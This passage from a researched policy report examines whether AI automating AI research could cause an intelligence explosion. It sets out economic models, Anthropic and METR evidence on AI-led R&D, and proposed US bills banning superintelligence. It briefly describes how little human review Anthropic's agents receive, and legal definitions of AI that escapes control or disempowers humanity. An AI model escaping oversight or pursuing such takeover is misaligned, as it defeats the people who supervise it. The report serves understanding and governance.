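| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
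| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with both acceleration and slowing. The exception, Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, is less reliable than it looks. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in the field, and they describe their measures of inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing quickly throughout the period. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining, and including those could raise r.

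Small differences in r have large effects. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results over the three fields and obtained λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e = 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They calculated that, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The software would by then have doubled nine times, making it roughly 500 times as good. The same calculation gives infinitely good software after 19 months, so the model must break down within about two months of the tenfold speed-up, if not sooner.

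An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists normally assume that λ is at most one, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is one and r stays the same, e falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

How far r exceeds one is more informative than whether it does. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, again with λ at one, e is about 0.065, so each doubling takes 4% less time than the last. The software would have to double 51 times, an improvement of about two quadrillion-fold, before progress was ten times as fast. Progress would technically be accelerating, but it would almost certainly run into some limit before then. At the top of Tadepalli's range, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, and at the bottom it takes 2.3 times as long.

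### When computing power runs short

The model so far leaves out the experiments that AI research requires. Experiments need chips, and a software explosion by definition gets no new ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this constraint among the strongest objections to the idea of a software explosion.

Suppose that each research result takes half a day of thinking and half a day of experiments. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both starting at one. The time per result is ½/L + ½/K days, so the number of results per day is

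F = 1/(½/L + ½/K)

Labour and compute are complements in this function, because more of one makes the other more valuable but cannot replace it. If L rises a hundredfold while K stays at one, the thinking takes almost no time, but the experiments still take half a day. With K at one, output cannot exceed two results a day, however large L becomes.

The table compares this with a case in which labour and compute are substitutes, using F = (½√L + ½√K)². The middle column uses the first function but assumes researchers can learn the same things from experiments a tenth of the size.

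| Research labour | Complements, fixed compute | Complements, experiments a tenth of the size | Substitutes, fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10.0 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 2,550 |

Once the cap stops research output from rising, E is constant and e becomes −β. With β at 1.01, e drops from 0.39 to about −1, so each doubling of the software takes about twice as long as the one before.

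The cap depends on how researchers divide their time today, and the even split was only an assumption. If experiments took a tenth of each day, the same function would allow a tenfold gain before compute became the limit. That would be a very large change even if the gains stopped there.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated whether staff and compute are substitutes or complements at AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards compute, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. It is above one for substitutes and below one for complements, and Whitfill and Wu estimated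 it at 2.58.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. The elasticity then came out at about zero, meaning that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing, so the same data support opposite conclusions. Both estimates are weak evidence, because there were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, which in the second version amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

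The usual reply is that better methods need fewer or smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and that more research could improve the extrapolation. AI systems might also choose their experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need no experiments. In the middle column of the table, a single improvement of this kind raises the cap from 2 to 20 but doesn't remove it. Whitfill and Wu argue more generally that a one-time improvement in extrapolation doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments throughout the explosion.

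More efficient software doesn't automatically let a company run more of the experiments that matter for its best model. If a new method halves the compute needed to train any model, the company can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it can also train a better flagship model, and the experiments relevant to that model become larger too. Some important methods also prove useful only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little. There is therefore a strong case for a substantial initial gain, but a much weaker one for endless acceleration.

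*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a direct test in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive with human teams, the paper proposes using AI labour in the experiment, or simply asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

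### Tasks that still need people

The assumption of full automation could also fail. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the 10% left to people limits the total speed-up to tenfold, however many copies of the AI are running. Tadepalli's central assumption is that tasks can partly substitute for one another, which raises the limit to about 370-fold.

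In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore needs two kinds of progress. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and it has to become efficient enough for the same chips to supply a growing workforce. Tadepalli estimated the returns to the first kind from METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. The estimated returns were 3.45, above the threshold of one, but the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. For the second kind, the figure was 1.07, only just above one. Both conditions held in 49% of the 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs that Tadepalli drew, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't resolve the objection in the previous section.

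Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Software that is 2.7 times as efficient scores about 6.5 points higher. By their estimate of the returns to research, progress would sustain itself if a 6.5-point gain also made research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

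Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold for a self-sustaining loop would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9% is an average, and they expect the more recent points to add more to productivity than the earlier ones.

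### What divides believers from sceptics

Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution concerns the quality of minds, whereas r measures the quantity of research labour. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The philosopher Ord (2026) says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such models really describe a "labour explosion". The models may understate what would happen, since an AI system could also work on becoming more intelligent. If Yudkowsky is right about the returns to intelligence, the estimates in the table are too low. But nobody has measured those returns, and evolution is a poor guide to how much compute an AI experiment needs.

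Forethought, a research organisation, has made the most detailed case for taking acceleration seriously. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then estimated that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They think it about 60% likely that progress would keep accelerating after that jump, at least at first, and put the chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year at about 20%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which is more cautious and calls the evidence preliminary and mixed.

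The jump and the acceleration are separate predictions. If automation made progress eight times as fast and e were exactly zero, a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take 17 days, and so would every later one. There would be more than twenty doublings a year without any acceleration after the initial jump.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, use much the same mathematics. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Ho and Whitfill, derives the same condition, that r must exceed one if research is fully automatic and compute is fixed. Ho and Whitfill accept that the estimates, at face value, make an explosion plausible. But they argue that historical data cannot settle the question, so they call for experiments.

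*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites other sceptics, including philosophers who think that arguments for a singularity take accelerating growth for granted. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could rapidly get better at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while its broader abilities improve slowly. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, say that bottlenecks or diminishing returns might keep capability growing at its present rate. They note that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, but they still favour preparing for faster growth.

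The disagreement is thus mainly about how far to trust a simple model outside the conditions in which researchers have tested it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked the model against growth of a few per cent a year. An explosion would be far outside that range.

### Physical and economic ceilings

No real quantity reaches infinity, and r must eventually fall below one as software approaches the best that its hardware allows. Some software is already close to that limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a routine that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can be made at most twice as fast. Bottlenecks can also move. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, training still costs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates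 for a while and then stalls on whatever AI hasn't improved.

The time needed to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits acceleration. The equation for dA/dt assumes that improvements feed back instantly, but a company has to train a new model before the model can do any research. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvement in each generation.

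Suppose each generation doubles the software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. With no lower limit on generation time, the process reaches infinity after 20 months. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about 18 months and growth becomes exponential, with the software doubling every month, or growing 4,096-fold a year. The limit prevents a singularity, but no existing institution could follow growth that fast.

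Companies can relax the limit on compute by buying more chips, and AI might help to pay for them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, and helps to produce more chips. The two chip loops are slower because they typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The size of the world economy also limits them. A $100 billion budget that tripled every year would exceed annual world output in its eighth year. Political opposition may limit growth long before that. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

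Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets around this in mathematics and coding, but in biology, training may have to wait for laboratory results.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop well below the theoretical limits of intelligence, for instance at the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. These limits are good reasons to reject the part of the curve where intelligence becomes infinite, but nobody has shown that any of them lies below superintelligence, so a policy of keeping AI below a particular level can't rely on them.

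### What a regulator would see

A regulator can't observe e directly and would have to estimate it from a few imprecise measurements of how fast AI systems are improving. The first doubling provides almost no information about e, because a doubling time of four months fits all three versions of the model. The second doubling would take 2.8 months if e is 0.5, four months if e is zero, and 5.7 months if e is −0.5.

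Good instruments would detect those differences, but according to Tadepalli, published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress vary by a factor of ten. The differences could also be much smaller, since at Tadepalli's central estimate the second doubling would be only about five days shorter than the first. Waiting for better evidence also leaves less time to act. With e at 0.5, the third doubling ends in the ninth month, less than five months before the model reaches infinity.

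A regulator could also mistake a temporary speed-up for an explosion. Progress speeds up while AI takes over work from people, even if it slows down again once AI has finished taking over that work. A growth spurt in one part of the process would look similar. The choice of scale can also make progress appear to accelerate or hide that it is accelerating. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

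Better data would narrow the uncertainty. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies already hold most of this information, so a government could ask for it without first deciding who is right about e.

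A legal trigger that depends on proof of accelerating growth would be a poor safeguard, because the proof might come too late or reflect only a temporary spurt. Speed is easier to observe than acceleration, and can be dangerous without it. Ord notes that if automation made progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of change would arrive every year. One of the policy options Chan and colleagues list is a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would apply equally to all three kinds of growth, if regulators could agree on a measure of capability.

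## How much of AI development is already done by AI?

Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence of AI companies' progress beyond what the companies chose to say. That year Anthropic published measurements of its research, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company, and OpenAI released loss figures for 13 of its models. Most of Anthropic's figures describe how much work AI does. The data from METR and OpenAI bear on the harder question of how much faster the models improve as a result.

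### Code and the people who review it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure counts only lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. If anything, the 80% figure is low, because the software that credits lines to Claude misses some of them, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically.

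The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it had never planned to have a person make them. People still had to review the new code, and reviewing it became a bottleneck.

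Staff estimates of their own productivity have a poor record. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In an early-2025 trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they felt faster. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed developers up, but that the trial method had become unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found the sample, framing and questions too weak for it to conclude much about risk.

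### Can AI choose the next experiment?

Anthropic gives each new model the same engineering test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

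The task never changed, so the comparison between models is fair. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and doesn't carry over to real training.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, which is harder to measure than speed. It took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points either way.

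Because the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments, Anthropic ran a control on 127 others where the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the judge, itself a Claude model, was not simply favouring Claude. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time against weak choices and 20% against strong ones, it does better than the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their choices are weak. The 20% may slightly understate the models' ability, because a model that proposed the same strong move as the researcher would not have beaten it.

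Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

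*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the same skill without relying on an AI judge's opinion. It used eight AI research problems, on topics such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always runs the experiments, on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

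The main result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach the score that an expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

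Yet the models' final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Both trends can be real, because work on a fixed problem usually brings diminishing returns. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours improving the score by 2%, a model that is slightly better from the start matches the expert's final score in half the computing time but still finishes only slightly ahead. The compute multiplier matters more to a company short of chips, and the final score matters more to anyone wondering whether AI finds things that people would miss. Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked answers.

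### The 26% estimate

The estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development comes from ratings made by a Claude model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, then sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the findings on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

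In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude was thus rating Claude, largely from written records, and a slightly generous reading of "leads" could move many tasks up a level. The rise in the share since February is more informative than the share itself if Anthropic rated both months the same way, because a constant bias would affect both. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much the tasks matter to progress. Anthropic calls the measures a prototype, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will let outside evaluators monitor them.

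The same exercise shows how little human supervision there can be. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August. Monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Engineers also see the results of the agents they direct, but software supervises most individual actions.

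### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

METR set out to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

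The part of the estimate that METR could publish relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to scores before October 2025 and another to scores after it, including those of unreleased models. The later line was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

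METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help the pace would have risen by about 20% instead of doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure of the 80%, and thought that other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

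Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust its finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than what was published, but METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

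A doubled pace would imply a much larger change for individual researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps to its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
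2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of each, so with the same compute for experiments, doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra's estimate for today is roughly tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, of about twelvefold, but self-reports are weak evidence. The second step matters most because it lets extra labour make up for missing compute. If labour and compute are strict complements and experiments take up half of the work, methods could not improve three times as fast without more compute.

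### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Progress in developers' models had sped up once before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

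The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts that continued into late 2026, that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, about a year later. This would also explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers, some of whom had already sped up.

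Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points well. Both alternatives are consistent with the public data, but neither can account for what METR saw and could not publish. METR's attribution to AI therefore remains plausible but unproven.

OpenAI's loss data come from a different company and use a measure that excludes reinforcement learning, so a late gain from reinforcement learning cannot directly explain them. In the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Nine months at the new rate would reduce loss about as much as five years at the old rate. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI but thought shared safety measures were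 more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

AI assistance is one possible cause of the steeper fall in loss. gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated ideas together and then used spare compute, loss would have dropped steeply even if people had done all the research.

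gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. Future data could help to decide. A stock of old ideas runs out, so on gw's account the fall should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is finding the improvements, the fall should continue or become steeper.

Two public capability indexes, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's MCI, do not show the 2026 break in trend that is clear in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on the discrepancy. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas on a benchmark a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its loss can improve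 without an equal gain in its benchmark scores. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### The case for doubt

When Anthropic published its June report, the computer scientist Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University told Scientific American that AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful but not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The magazine also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier.

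Giansiracusa is right about the code, because a company can produce eight times as much of it without building better models any faster. But both critics were responding to the evidence available in June, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data. Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to want outside measurement, but a weaker reason to dismiss METR, which was unpaid and reached its own conclusions, although Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence the public could see.

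A better reason for doubt is that these tests leave out some of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well a model designs experiments for a fixed problem, but not whether it can pick a problem worth solving. In its June report, Anthropic conceded that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still had large gaps, in both engineering and research.

Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good goals, each researcher can steer far more work than before. That would speed research up without making it autonomous. This is consistent with Anthropic's ratings, in which AI leads a quarter of the work and completes none of it alone.

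### From assisted to autonomous

By August 2026, people and AI were doing most of the AI development work at Anthropic together, and AI led a growing part of it, but people still chose the research directions and decided which results to trust. AI is very likely making the work faster, but the public evidence can't establish by how much, and it doesn't yet show the compounding that defines an intelligence explosion. METR fitted a steeper straight line to Anthropic's scores, which is the pattern a single jump in speed would produce. Compounding would make the line keep getting steeper, but a year of data from a handful of models is too little to tell whether that is happening.

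No single moment separates assisted from autonomous development in these data. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months as Claude took over different kinds of task at different times, and the rating depends on where a judge draws the line between collaborating and leading. METR's tests were also near their upper limit when it found that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

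A company and its reviewers can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even with the same internal data. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Three months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's own range for the speed-up in October was 1.3 to 3 times, which extends below and above a doubling. If a rule had taken effect when progress doubled, Anthropic and METR would have disagreed about whether it already applied.

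## Can a law define superintelligence well enough to ban it?

Anthropic and METR could disagree about a threshold without serious consequences because Anthropic had set it for itself. Under a criminal ban on superintelligence, a court would have to settle such disagreements using the definition in the law. Campaigners and lawmakers have proposed several definitions since 2025, and some cover far more systems than others.

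### A statement and a bill

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the institute's definition as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described this as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or whether a system qualifies, which a criminal statute would have to specify.

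Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their ban would be permanent. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two parts, and a system that meets either part counts:

- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of areas or tasks, or someone could easily modify it so that it did.
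- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would end once the department was staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

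People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, with support from several employees of AI companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Looking to the next Congress, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in November aimed only at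 recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

### Better than which humans?

The sponsors have described the ban inconsistently. Their summary set the threshold at "match or exceed", but their announcement the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". According to Stan, the text they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

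The table compares these wordings with two others. One comes from LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal testing programme. The other is the definition of full artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Aguirre (2025), *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the Future of Life Institute's executive director.

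| Text | Standard of comparison | How many tasks? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Outperforms all humans | Most cognitive tasks | None |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range | None; easy modifications count |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Stan describes it | Exceeds human performance | Most domains or tasks | None |
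| Hawley's bill | Matches or exceeds human cognition | Most domains | Long autonomous operation and potential self-modification to escape control |
| Aguirre's "full" AGI | Equals or exceeds top human experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Can learn new skills and transfer them to new domains |

Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks. A model does better than a typical adult on 90 of them, better than a typical professional in the relevant field on 60, and better than anyone alive on 20. It isn't superintelligent by the Statement's definition, because it outperforms everyone on fewer than half the tasks. It almost certainly is by the wording of Sanders and Casar's summary, since 60 or 90 tasks would normally count as a broad range. Under the introduced text, the answer depends on whether "human" means a typical adult, a professional or the best person in the world.

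Existing systems are similarly uneven. AI models now solve mathematical problems that had defeated specialists, yet they fall short on much ordinary professional work, and Anthropic rates Claude as doing none of the company's research fully autonomously. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which usually means AI that roughly equals human reasoning in all areas. If Brockman was right, Astra met the summary's definition of superintelligence on the day the sponsors published it.

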